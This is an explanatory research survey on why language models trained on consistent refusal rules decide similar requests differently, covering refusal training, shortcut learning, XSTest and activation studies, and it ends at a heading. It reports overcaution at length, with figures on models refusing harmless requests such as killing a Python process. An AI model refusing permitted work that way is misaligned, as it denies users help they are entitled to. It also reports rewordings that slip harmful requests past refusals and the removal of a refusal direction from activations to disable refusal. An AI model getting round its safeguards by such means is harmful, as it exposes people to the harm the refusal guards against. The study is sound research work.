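# Surface cues and inconsistent refusals: why models trained on consistent rules decide similar requests differently

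## How a rule that is consistent on paper reaches a trained model

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a request, and the companies that build them train them to decline some requests. Several developers publish the rules they train toward in a model specification, a document that states how a model should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution. Models depart from these documents by refusing harmless requests that contain a violent word and by fulfilling harmful requests that they would have declined in another phrasing. Some of these departures occur where the written rule is clear.

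*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of needless refusals, includes the request "how do I kill a Python process". "Kill" is the ordinary technical term for stopping a process, which here means a running program written in the programming language Python. Suppose a developer's rule is to refuse help with injuring people and answer everything else. The rule permits an answer because stopping a program injures nobody, but a model trained on the rule may still refuse.

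The rule itself contains no contradiction. Every request either asks for help with injuring people or does not, so the rule never requires a model to both refuse and answer the same request. Borderline requests, such as a question about boxing technique, show that the rule is vague in places, which is a different defect from contradiction.

### Two kinds of consistency

Written rules are textually consistent if they never both require and forbid the same response in the same situation. Let *m* be a situation, meaning what a person asks and any context that bears on it, and let Req(*m*) and Forb(*m*) be the sets of responses that the rules require and forbid in *m*. Textual consistency then means that Req(*m*) and Forb(*m*) have no member in common for any *m*. The one-sentence rule meets this condition, and it also assigns each situation a single decision, R(*m*), which is either "refuse"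 or "answer".

A model never receives a situation, however. It receives a string of characters. Write μ(*s*) for the meaning of a string *s*, and *f*(*s*) for the model's decision on it. Behavioral consistency means that the model gives the same decision to requests that the rule treats alike, however people word them:

if R(μ(*s*)) = R(μ(*t*)), then *f*(*s*) = *f*(*t*).

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) makes a narrower version of this demand of safety classifiers, the separate models that run alongside a language model and label text as safe or unsafe. A classifier should give the same label to a text and every paraphrase that keeps its meaning. *Position* (2026), which urges developers to optimize models for self-consistency, extends the idea to answers of any kind.

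The document defines R, a function over meanings, while training produces *f*, a function over strings. Two wordings of one request have the same meaning, so R must give them the same decision, but they are different inputs to *f*, which can give them different outputs. Proving that the document contains no contradictions therefore doesn't show that the model will decide consistently.

Behavioral consistency is also weaker than correctness, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. With two possible decisions, a model can be consistent in exactly four ways: it can always refuse, always answer, follow the rule, or invert it. Of these, only following the rule handles both harmful and harmless requests correctly. Any usable model handles at least one of each correctly, so every wrong decision it makes is also an inconsistency.

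Whether two requests count as alike depends on the rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two prompts that asked OpenAI's model o3 for the same technical information. The model answered one in full and refused the other. This is a failure of behavioral consistency if the rule concerns what information the model provides. It is less clearly a failure if the rule concerns the user's apparent intent, because wording is evidence of intent and one prompt implied a harmful purpose more openly than the other. The OpenAI team treated the information provided as what matters and rewrote its policy around the content of the response.

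A cleaner test rewords a request without changing its meaning, so the correct decision stays the same. The flip rate is the share of items whose decision changes under such rewording. Studies compute it in different ways, which can give very different rates for the same behavior. Suppose a model sees one request in ten wordings, the original and nine others, and answers seven, including the original, but refuses three. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures agreement with the most common response, which here is 70 percent, or 30 percent disagreement. Comparing each rewording with the original gives three changes in nine, or 33 percent. Counting an item as flipped when any rewording changes the decision gives 100 percent.

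Two further complications affect every such figure. First, models usually pick their words partly at random, so a decision can change even when the request's wording doesn't. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* avoids this by always taking the most probable next word. Second, a paraphrase can change a request's meaning, in which case a changed decision may be right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) faults earlier studies for weak checks on whether paraphrases kept the same meaning. It also finds inconsistency well outside refusals, with models often answering a factual question correctly but failing on an equivalent rewording, or the reverse.

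### From the document to the weights

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people. Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude. At both companies, the document can shape the model's habits only through training.

Refusal training is the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that teaches a model which requests to decline. Both methods start with a collection of prompts. In fine-tuning, people or another model write a suitable response to each prompt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that response to the prompt more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Both methods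 indirectly set the model's decision boundary, which divides the inputs it refuses from those it answers.

The written rule enters this process through the responses and the scores. In 2022 *Constitutional AI* introduced a method that used a short list of principles, applied by an AI system, in place of human labels for harm. Principles as general as "choose the less harmful response" leave the grader much discretion, and Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tried to reduce it. They broke a policy into yes-or-no propositions about a response, for instance that it contains an apology, that it declines the request, or that it judges the user. A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true of a response *c* to a prompt *p*. The total reward is then

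R_total(*p*, *c*) = R_helpful(*p*, *c*) + Σ *w*ᵢ φᵢ(*p*, *c*),

where R_helpful comes from a separate model of what users find helpful and the weights *w*ᵢ come from fitting the sum to example rankings.

Part of the rule can already be lost at this step. Mu and colleagues checked their graders against 518 responses that they had labeled by hand and had also used to tune the grader's instructions. The smallest grader judged 44 percent of propositions correctly and the largest 94 percent, so even the largest passed on a slightly different policy from the written one. The safety prompts consisted of about 6,700 conversations, a small sample of what users might type.

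Until late 2024, the text of a rule usually reached only the grader, not the model being trained. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) notes that earlier methods used specifications only to generate labels, so a model had to infer the rule from examples, and attributes poor decision boundaries to this. In the paper's method, a model answers prompts that include the relevant policy and reasons about that policy in writing. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on the requests, reasoning and answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning with a grader that can read the policy. The trained model can then recall parts of the policy and apply them before it answers.

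Yuan and colleagues kept most of this procedure for GPT-5 but changed the reward. One grader scores how well a response follows the policy, *s*, and another scores how much it helps the user, *h*. Both scores are between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* · *s*. A very helpful response that clearly violates the policy earns nothing. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and so earn 0.5. Anthropic uses its constitution at more stages of training. Claude generates documents that help later models learn the constitution, conversations to which it might apply, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses.

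These methods show the model different amounts of the document, but each reward described above scores one response to one prompt. No term in Mu's sum or Yuan's product compares the decisions on two wordings of the same request. If the model refuses one wording and answers the other, the error affects the reward only if the wrongly decided wording is among the training prompts. *Position* proposes addressing this with an objective defined over pairs of inputs and their outputs.

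OpenAI gives four reasons why its models depart from its specification. Training may lag behind revisions to the specification, and it may accidentally teach behavior that contradicts it. Training also cannot cover every situation. Finally, a model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong when circumstances change. The last two problems would remain even if the specification never changed again and the developers made no mistakes.

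*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often models comply with the Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 of its clauses. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. These figures do not give an error rate for refusal decisions, because the prompts are simple everyday ones and cover tone and honesty as well as refusals. They do show that models sometimes fail to comply on ordinary requests, even when no one is trying to trick them.

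### Two errors, and a rule that scores 95 percent

False refusal is declining a request that the rule permits, and harmful compliance is fulfilling one that it forbids. Many papers call false refusal over-refusal or exaggerated safety. A test has to count both errors because either is easy to eliminate by allowing more of the other. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for current models that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, because a model that declined everything would rank first if only refusals counted.

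Counting both errors is still not enough if the harmful and harmless prompts look different. Röttger and colleagues therefore built contrast pairs, which are two similarly worded requests that the rule treats differently. Replacing the Python process with a person reverses the correct decision but leaves most of the sentence unchanged. The page for Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, with responses from 81 models, now lists that test as saturated, so the Python request is more useful as an illustration than as a challenge for the newest systems.

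An invented example shows what contrast pairs guard against. A developer trains a model on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. Alarming words such as "kill" occur in 475 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the benign ones. A crude keyword rule would refuse every prompt that contains an alarming word and answer the rest.

| | Contains an alarming word | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (500) | 475 correct refusals | 25 cases of harmful compliance |
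| Benign (500) | 25 false refusals | 475 correct answers |

The keyword rule decides 950 of the 1,000 training prompts correctly, or 95 percent, although it has nothing to do with injury. It is wrong on benign prompts that contain alarming words and on harmful prompts that do not. If *q* is the share of such prompts in a test, the rule scores 1 − *q*. In training *q* was 0.05, and the rule would score about the same on new prompts drawn from the same mixture. On a test made only of such prompts, *q* is 1 and the rule gets every item wrong. On contrast pairs in which both members contain an alarming word, *q* is one half, because the rule refuses both prompts and only one is harmful.

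The alarming word is a surface cue, meaning a word, topic, sentence form or format that accompanies harmful requests in the training data but doesn't make a request harmful. Shortcut learning is relying on a feature that predicts the label in training but isn't what the label is about. The example shows that a model can score high on familiar prompts after learning the wrong rule. It doesn't prove that a real model would learn the keyword rule, because fifty of the thousand prompts contradict that rule, and a large network could learn the intended rule from them or memorize them as exceptions.

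Some developers add harmless requests to safety training data so that models don't learn to refuse based on surface cues. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, reports that without such additions its safety data would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals. The cue would have been the sentence form, a one-line instruction to write or explain something. To prevent this, a model rewrote short prompts into harmless requests of the same form, keeping sensitive words where they sounded natural. Mu and colleagues had also added permitted requests close to the boundary, such as requests to classify harmful text.

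### Four places to put the blame

Researchers have offered four explanations of why a consistent rule leads to inconsistent decisions. One is that the model has learned cues (words, topics and sentence forms) instead of the rule, much as in the keyword example. Another is that the model detects whether a request is harmful, but this does not reliably determine whether it refuses.

Another possible cause is the training examples, since many rules can fit the same set of correct responses. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that demonstrations leave open which rule the developer intended. The remaining explanation is that the written rule was not consistent to begin with. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports thousands of cases of contradiction or ambiguity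 in model specifications, and Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that they expect the document to be unclear or even contradictory in places.

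## The view that models learn words, topics and sentence forms in place of the rule

The cue explanation holds that refusal training produces many habits like the invented keyword rule, tied to topics and sentence forms as well as to single words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) expresses the idea as a sum,

φ(*x*) = φ_sem(*x*) + φ_surf(*x*),

where φ_sem is the signal that a prompt *x* carries about what the user wants and φ_surf is the signal from its wording. The sum is a conceptual aid, since a network need not keep the two signals apart. The developer wants refusal to depend on the first term, but in the training data the two usually point the same way.

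### Cues in earlier language systems

Before false refusal became a research topic, researchers had found simpler language systems relying on cues, and they could often inspect the training data. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier labeled 67 percent of one widely used dataset correctly, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common label.

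Many workers wrote false statements by negating something, so "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction, and neutral hypotheses tended to be long. Systems that were also given the premise apparently used these cues too. The best of three scored 93 percent on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73 percent on the rest. The lower score is still far above chance, so the system had also learned something about inference. Deleting the easy examples wouldn't have solved the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels.

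McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a subtler habit, the assumption that a premise implies any sentence made from its own words. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported this assumption and 261 contradicted it. The researchers tested four trained systems on new sentences. The systems were almost always right when the assumption gave the correct answer, but when it didn't, they mostly scored below 10 percent, where guessing would score 50. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored 0 percent on sentences that swapped subject and object, so it treated "The judge called the lawyer" as implying that the lawyer called the judge. Other research had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, which suggests that it had the information it needed but did not use it.

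The 261 counterexamples did little to prevent this. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation that the hypothesis lacked, so a model could handle those 133 by learning a second cue about negation while keeping the first.

The closest precedent for false refusal comes from content moderation. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments to detect toxic ones. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. About 9.6 percent of comments in a sample from the same source were toxic, so roughly 58 percent of the comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The network could use context, but the data contained too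 few harmless uses of the word for training to correct the errors.

Dixon and colleagues then changed the data to test this diagnosis. They added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected identity terms to one copy of the training set, and 4,620 randomly chosen passages to another. A measure of how much the false positive rate varied between terms fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the targeted passages and rose slightly to 77.7 with the random ones. Overall performance barely changed. Because the two sets differed only in the content of the added passages, this is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between words and errors.

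*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped such cases from vision and language under the name "shortcut learning". Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on grass but fails when a cow stands on a beach. An ordinary held-out test can't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut also works on test data that resemble the training data. More data of the same sort rarely removes it either, since most photographs of cows include grass.

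Geirhos and colleagues also recommend that researchers not credit a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. That is a sensible burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about any particular model, and it doesn't settle whether the problem went away as language models improved. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which models picked up patterns from examples in the prompt. Larger models in those studies still learned shortcuts, and in several studies they were more prone to it than smaller ones.

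### XSTest and the diagnosis of lexical overfitting

Röttger and colleagues were the first to test systematically whether chatbots refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Their test, XSTest, contains 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types, all of which share vocabulary with unsafe requests. It also includes 200 unsafe counterparts for contrast. The researchers read every response and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, such as a reply that declines and then answers anyway.

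The table shows how often Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused the safe questions. Meta originally supplied Llama 2 with a system prompt that emphasized safety (a system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request).

| Type of safe question | Example of subject | Llama 2 with system prompt | Llama 2 without | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
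| Words with two meanings | buying a can of coke | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Figures of speech | killing time | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| Safe targets | killing weeds | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | weapons in Minecraft | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Definitions | what armed robbery is | 40% | 4% | 4% |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | white grapes | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| Nonsense discrimination, real group | inability to time-travel | 16% | 4% | 0% |
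| Historical events | the Trail of Tears | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Privacy of public entities | address of the White House | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 16% | 52% |
| All 250 | | 38% | 14% | 6.4% |

Partial refusals added 21.6 percentage points for Llama 2 with its system prompt, 15.6 without it and 2 for GPT-4. All three setups fully refused at least 97.5 percent of the unsafe questions. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, had the opposite problem, fully refusing under 1 percent of safe questions but only 23.5 percent of unsafe ones. A system prompt about safety raised those figures to 9.6 and 87.5 percent.

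Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models react too strongly to certain words and phrases, which they called "lexical overfitting". They suggested that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts when Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 for safety. Meta had not published the data, so they couldn't count the words, as Dixon and colleagues could in their own training set. The XSTest diagnosis therefore rests on the pattern of errors.

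Llama 2 with its system prompt fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions and 99.5 percent of the unsafe ones. A model that reacted only to the alarming word would refuse a safe question about as often as its unsafe counterpart, so something else in the sentence affected the decision. The model may still not have understood intent, because changing "a Python process" to "a person" also changes the words, and a model could add up evidence from several words without working out what the user wants.

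In one experiment in the more recent *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a small reasoning model trained with standard reinforcement learning refused 94.67 percent of 150 benign requests derived from harmful ones, about as often as it refused the harmful ones. But a model that refuses almost everything would produce the same result without relying on any particular cue.

Some XSTest errors don't seem to be caused by particular words. When a question was about a game or a film, Llama 2 usually acknowledged the safe context but still refused, in one case saying it would not advise on killing someone "whether in a video game or in real life". GPT-4's errors were concentrated in questions about the private details of fictional characters, which suggests that the topic triggered the refusals more than any alarming word did. Removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38 to 14 percent without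 changing its weights, so an association learned in training can't be the whole cause. The instructions must also affect how strongly that association influences the decision.

XSTest also tests only part of the cue explanation. Its unsafe questions mostly use the same alarming words as the safe ones, so it can't show whether a model answers harmful requests that lack such words.

### Why training would favor a cue

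The general argument that training favors cues starts from the loss, the quantity that a training algorithm tries to reduce. Suppose that a model gives each prompt a score *f*(*x*), positive for "refuse" and negative for "answer", and let *y* be +1 if the correct decision is to refuse and −1 if it is to answer. The margin *m* = *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The logistic loss, a standard choice for two-way decisions, is

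ℓ(*m*) = ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)),

and its slope has the size 1 / (1 + *e*^*m*). The slope determines how hard an example pulls on the model's weights.

| Margin | Loss | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

An example with a margin of 4 affects training about 28 times less than one with a margin of 0, regardless of how the model reached the correct decision. Once the model can use a cue to decide an example correctly and confidently, that example does little to teach it anything else.

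For the invented set of 1,000 training prompts, we can simplify the model to two features, the alarming word and the user's intent. Each is either +1 or −1. Intent always gives the correct decision, and we first assume that the word does too. Before training, every margin is 0 and the total pull toward using intent is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. If the model learns the word first, that pull falls to 119 when the margins reach 2 and to 18 when they reach 4.

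In the original example, 50 of the 1,000 prompts contradicted the word. As the model relies more on the word, it becomes confidently wrong on those 50, and they pull harder. If *a* is the weight on the word, the two groups balance when

950 / (1 + *e*^*a*) = 50 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*)),

which gives *e*^*a* = 19 and *a* ≈ 2.94. The pull toward intent is then 95, less than a fifth of its starting value, and half of it comes from the 50 exceptions. Each exception pulls 19 times as hard as an ordinary prompt. Cues therefore slow the learning of intent without stopping it, provided that the data contain exceptions. The model might still memorize the exceptions or cover them with a second cue, as with the negations that McCoy and colleagues found.

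The calculation assumed that the model learns the word first, but the loss alone doesn't guarantee this. At the start of training, the pull toward intent is 500 and the pull toward the word is (950 − 50) × 0.5 = 450. If both features were equally easy to extract from a prompt, the model would learn intent slightly faster, so the argument works only if the word is easier to extract.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general result about this competition. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the strengths of two features, roughly how prominent each is in the data as the network represents them, and let *z*₂* be the trained network's response to the second. If the first feature is stronger and the two are coupled, meaning that they occur together in examples, then

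d*z*₂* / d(*s*₁²) < 0.

Strengthening the dominant feature thus reduces what the network ends up learning about the weaker one. In a small demonstration, shifting the training points slightly let a network separate two classes along one axis, and it then ignored the other axis. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not change this. The proof covers two classes, two features and a linear approximation of very wide networks. According to the same paper, starvation can be useful, because if the dominant feature also holds in deployment, ignoring weaker ones prevents overfitting.

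The two-way calculation doesn't apply exactly to chatbots, because fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two options, on every word of the response. Earlier research found that the first word or word fragment largely determines whether a response is a refusal, so the calculation is a reasonable approximation for that part of the response. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead, so the figures above don't carry over directly. It is also far from obvious that intent is harder to extract than vocabulary for a model that has already learned from trillions of words.

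Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer some evidence that models at least start out treating the two kinds of prompt alike. They fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse over 90 percent of toxic prompts, and refusals of harmless prompts that merely seemed toxic passed 20 percent. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much a training step on one prompt *x* changes the response to another prompt *x′*. To a first approximation,

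Δ*P*(refuse | *x′*) ∝ *K*(*x′*, *x*),

where *K* measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's weights. In samples of 25 prompts of each kind, *K* between toxic and seemingly toxic prompts was high from the beginning and stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Each lesson in refusing a toxic prompt therefore also raised the probability of refusing a harmless lookalike.

This explains the spread of refusal in terms the researchers could measure. It doesn't identify the cue, because two prompts can have a high *K* if they share words, a topic or a form of question. The models also distinguished the two kinds of prompt to some extent, since otherwise the refusal rates would have been much closer.

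### Harmless remnants of harmful prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tried to isolate what a model learns from harmful training prompts besides the harm. A harmful prompt usually contains harmless parts too, such as a mention of making a video or the phrase "can you help me". Refusal training pairs the whole prompt with a refusal, so the model may learn to treat the harmless parts as cues to refuse.

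The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract these parts. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o listed the harmless events, then rewrote the prompt to remove the harm while keeping those events and changing as little as possible. One result was a request about retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. The researchers checked each rewritten request by submitting it to GPT-4o, and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o declined to answer. They call the resulting requests refusal triggers.

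They then had GPT-4o reword the triggers at three levels. Level 1 keeps every person, object and action but may use different words. Level 2 may drop one of these elements, and level 3 may drop any number, which leaves a vaguer request. If the model had learned to refuse these harmless elements, it should refuse less often at each successive level.

The training objective mixed two kinds of data,

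*L* = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on benign prompts with answers),

so α = 1 means that benign data had no influence at all. The table shows refusal rates for a version of Llama 3 8B that someone had modified to refuse very little.

| Harmless request | Before refusal training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 rewording | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
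| Level 2 rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The α = 1 column provides little evidence about cues, because that model was trained only on refusals and so refused nearly everything regardless of wording. In the mixed condition, which is more informative, refusals fell by 26 points between the original triggers and the vaguest rewordings, as the cue explanation predicts.

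Replacing the words at level 1 while keeping the people, objects and actions lowered refusals by less than one point. If particular words had been responsible, refusals should have fallen far more. The cue seems to be closer to a topic or situation, which makes "lexical overfitting" too narrow a name for it. Even at level 3, the model refused 45 percent of requests that it had almost never refused before training, so much of what it learned was broader than the details that the rewording removed.

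Llama 2, trained with a variant of the method, showed a similar decline at α = 0.2, refusing 66.9 percent of the original triggers but only 31.7 percent of the level 3 rewordings. Part of that gap existed before training, when the model refused 22.2 percent of the original triggers and 3.2 percent of the rewordings. Training raised the refusal rate by about 45 points on the original triggers and 29 points on the rewordings.

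Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's internal activations on ordinary test requests with its activations on the triggers. The requests it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because they used the model trained with α = 1 and measured activations in the later layers at the end of the prompt, where the model may already be preparing its response. Requests about to be refused could resemble one another there whatever caused the refusal.

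Xue and colleagues' attempt at a repair is more persuasive, because they changed the training data and observed the effect. For the benign part of the data, they compared about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, with only 248 examples built from the triggers and paired with helpful answers. The table gives the results for the modified Llama 3.

| Test | Before refusal training | About 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
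|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests refused* | | | |
| General dialogue (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Benign counterparts of harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard borderline requests (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful requests fulfilled* | | | |
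| SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The smaller set produced far fewer false refusals on every test. Across all four combinations of model and training method, it did better in 19 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other. But by the paper's own figures, false refusals were still more common than before training in 16 of the 20 comparisons and less common in only two, although its text describes them as falling below that earlier level. The matched examples also led to more harmful compliance than the generic ones on every test. For the modified Llama 3, the increase was 2 to 7 points, much less than the fall in false refusals. The increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where compliance on SorryBench rose from 8.2 to 25.3 percent.

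The 248 matched examples differ from Alpaca in many ways besides their resemblance to the harmful prompts, but a further comparison partly addresses this problem. When the researchers built the benign set from level 2 rewordings of the triggers, refusals on general dialogue rose from 21.1 to 54.6 percent, almost as high as with Alpaca. With level 3 rewordings, the rate was 60.3 percent. Benign examples seem to help when they closely match the harmful ones, which agrees with what Dixon and colleagues found for identity terms and with the disproportionate effect of exceptions in the calculation above.

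Surface cues don't explain refusals of school mathematics problems well, because these problems have little in common with harmful prompts. The modified Llama 3 refused 96 percent of them when trained with generic benign data. Xue and colleagues point out that database terms such as "inject" and "drop" sound dangerous in other settings, but this can't explain refusals of arithmetic. The same training made a Qwen model refuse 30 percent of the mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning on the modified Llama 3 produced no such refusals. At least some of the false refusals in the experiment probably reflect a general tendency to refuse, which was much stronger with one model and training method than with others.

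The scoring adds some uncertainty. Xue and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Röttger and colleagues had compared a similar method with their own reading of responses to safe questions. The method put GPT-4's rate of full and partial refusals at 13.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent from reading, and Llama 2's at 48.4 percent, compared with 59.6 percent. One reply it misclassified began by expressing sympathy over a dead hamster. Errors of that size could account for the small differences between tests, but not for a fall from 96 percent to 1 percent.

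### When sentence form overrides meaning

Grammar is another possible cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 statements linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. The statements came from different domains, including countries, occupations and genres, and each domain had its own template. All the templates meant roughly that the first name is related to the second, so the form of the sentence, rather than its meaning, indicated the domain.

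The researchers then asked the models to supply the second name in five conditions. The exact condition repeated the training wording. The synonym and antonym conditions kept the template but replaced key words with synonyms or antonyms. The disfluent condition filled the template with random words of the right parts of speech, which produced nonsense. The paraphrase condition kept the meaning but changed the template. Each condition also had a cross-domain version, which put a pair from one domain into a template from another. The table shows the share of correct names, in-domain and then cross-domain, for the instruction-tuned models, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

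| Condition | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Within a domain, the models gave the expected name about as often when the sentence contained antonyms as when it contained synonyms. Moving the same pair into another domain's template cut the score by 37 to 54 points in the exact, synonym and antonym conditions. A model that had only memorized the pairs would have scored well in both templates. In these conditions, the form of the sentence affected the answer more than its meaning did.

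Sentence form alone was not enough, however. The paper opens with a model that answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but in the controlled experiment models gave the right name for nonsense sentences at most 27 percent of the time. Larger models also handled paraphrases within a domain better, with scores rising from 0.53 to 0.84, but they did not improve consistently across domains.

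Because the researchers gave each domain a single template, the experiment shows that models can learn such a cue when it is nearly perfect. Ordinary training data are messier, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models trained on real data, using templates from a public instruction dataset that had formed part of OLMo-2's training. On a task of judging the sentiment of short messages, the 7B model's score in the synonym condition fell from 0.85 in-domain to 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. In this test, the researchers counted a template as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording. That definition creates some of the gap, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close variant.

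The researchers call the GPT-4o result speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on. They also did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and might recover the meaning in those steps. In the models they did test, sentence form also affected how often a model refused a request.

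## The view that models recognise harm but do not reliably act on it

According to the cue explanation, models make errors in detecting harm. A rival explanation is that they detect harm fairly well but do not consistently act on it when deciding whether to refuse.

A threshold rule makes the two accounts easier to compare. Let *h*(*s*) be the model's internal estimate of how harmful a request *s* is, and suppose that the model refuses when

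*h*(*s*) > θ(*s*).

The cue explanation holds that surface cues distort the harm estimate *h*. The rival account holds that *h* is roughly right, but the threshold θ shifts with things irrelevant to the rule, such as phrasing or setting. A real network need not contain a single estimate or a single threshold, but researchers can still test the rival account. If it is right, the model should internally represent some wrongly refused requests as harmless and some wrongly answered ones as harmful.

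### Directions in a model's activations

Checking this requires reading *h* from a running model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

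The usual way to find a direction is a difference of means. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token, average each group and subtract:

*r* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

Dividing by the length makes *r* one unit long. A request with activations *x* then has the score *x* · *r*, which measures how far *x* lies along *r*.

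In an invented model with only two activations, harmful requests might average (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.8, −0.6). The two averages score 3.4 and −1.6, so the midpoint is 0.9. A new request at (3, 2) scores 1.2, slightly on the harmful side.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*r*. With α = 2, the request at (3, 2) moves to (4.6, 0.8) and scores 3.2. If the model's output also changes, the direction can affect behavior, which a correlation alone would not show. A careful test compares the result with that of adding a random direction of the same length, because any large change may disrupt a model.

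*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made this method popular in the study of refusal. Removing one direction from chat models' activations largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Other researchers often used the same direction as a measure of harm. But chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a difference in activations between the two groups could reflect either the harm or the upcoming refusal.

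### Separate signals for harm and refusal

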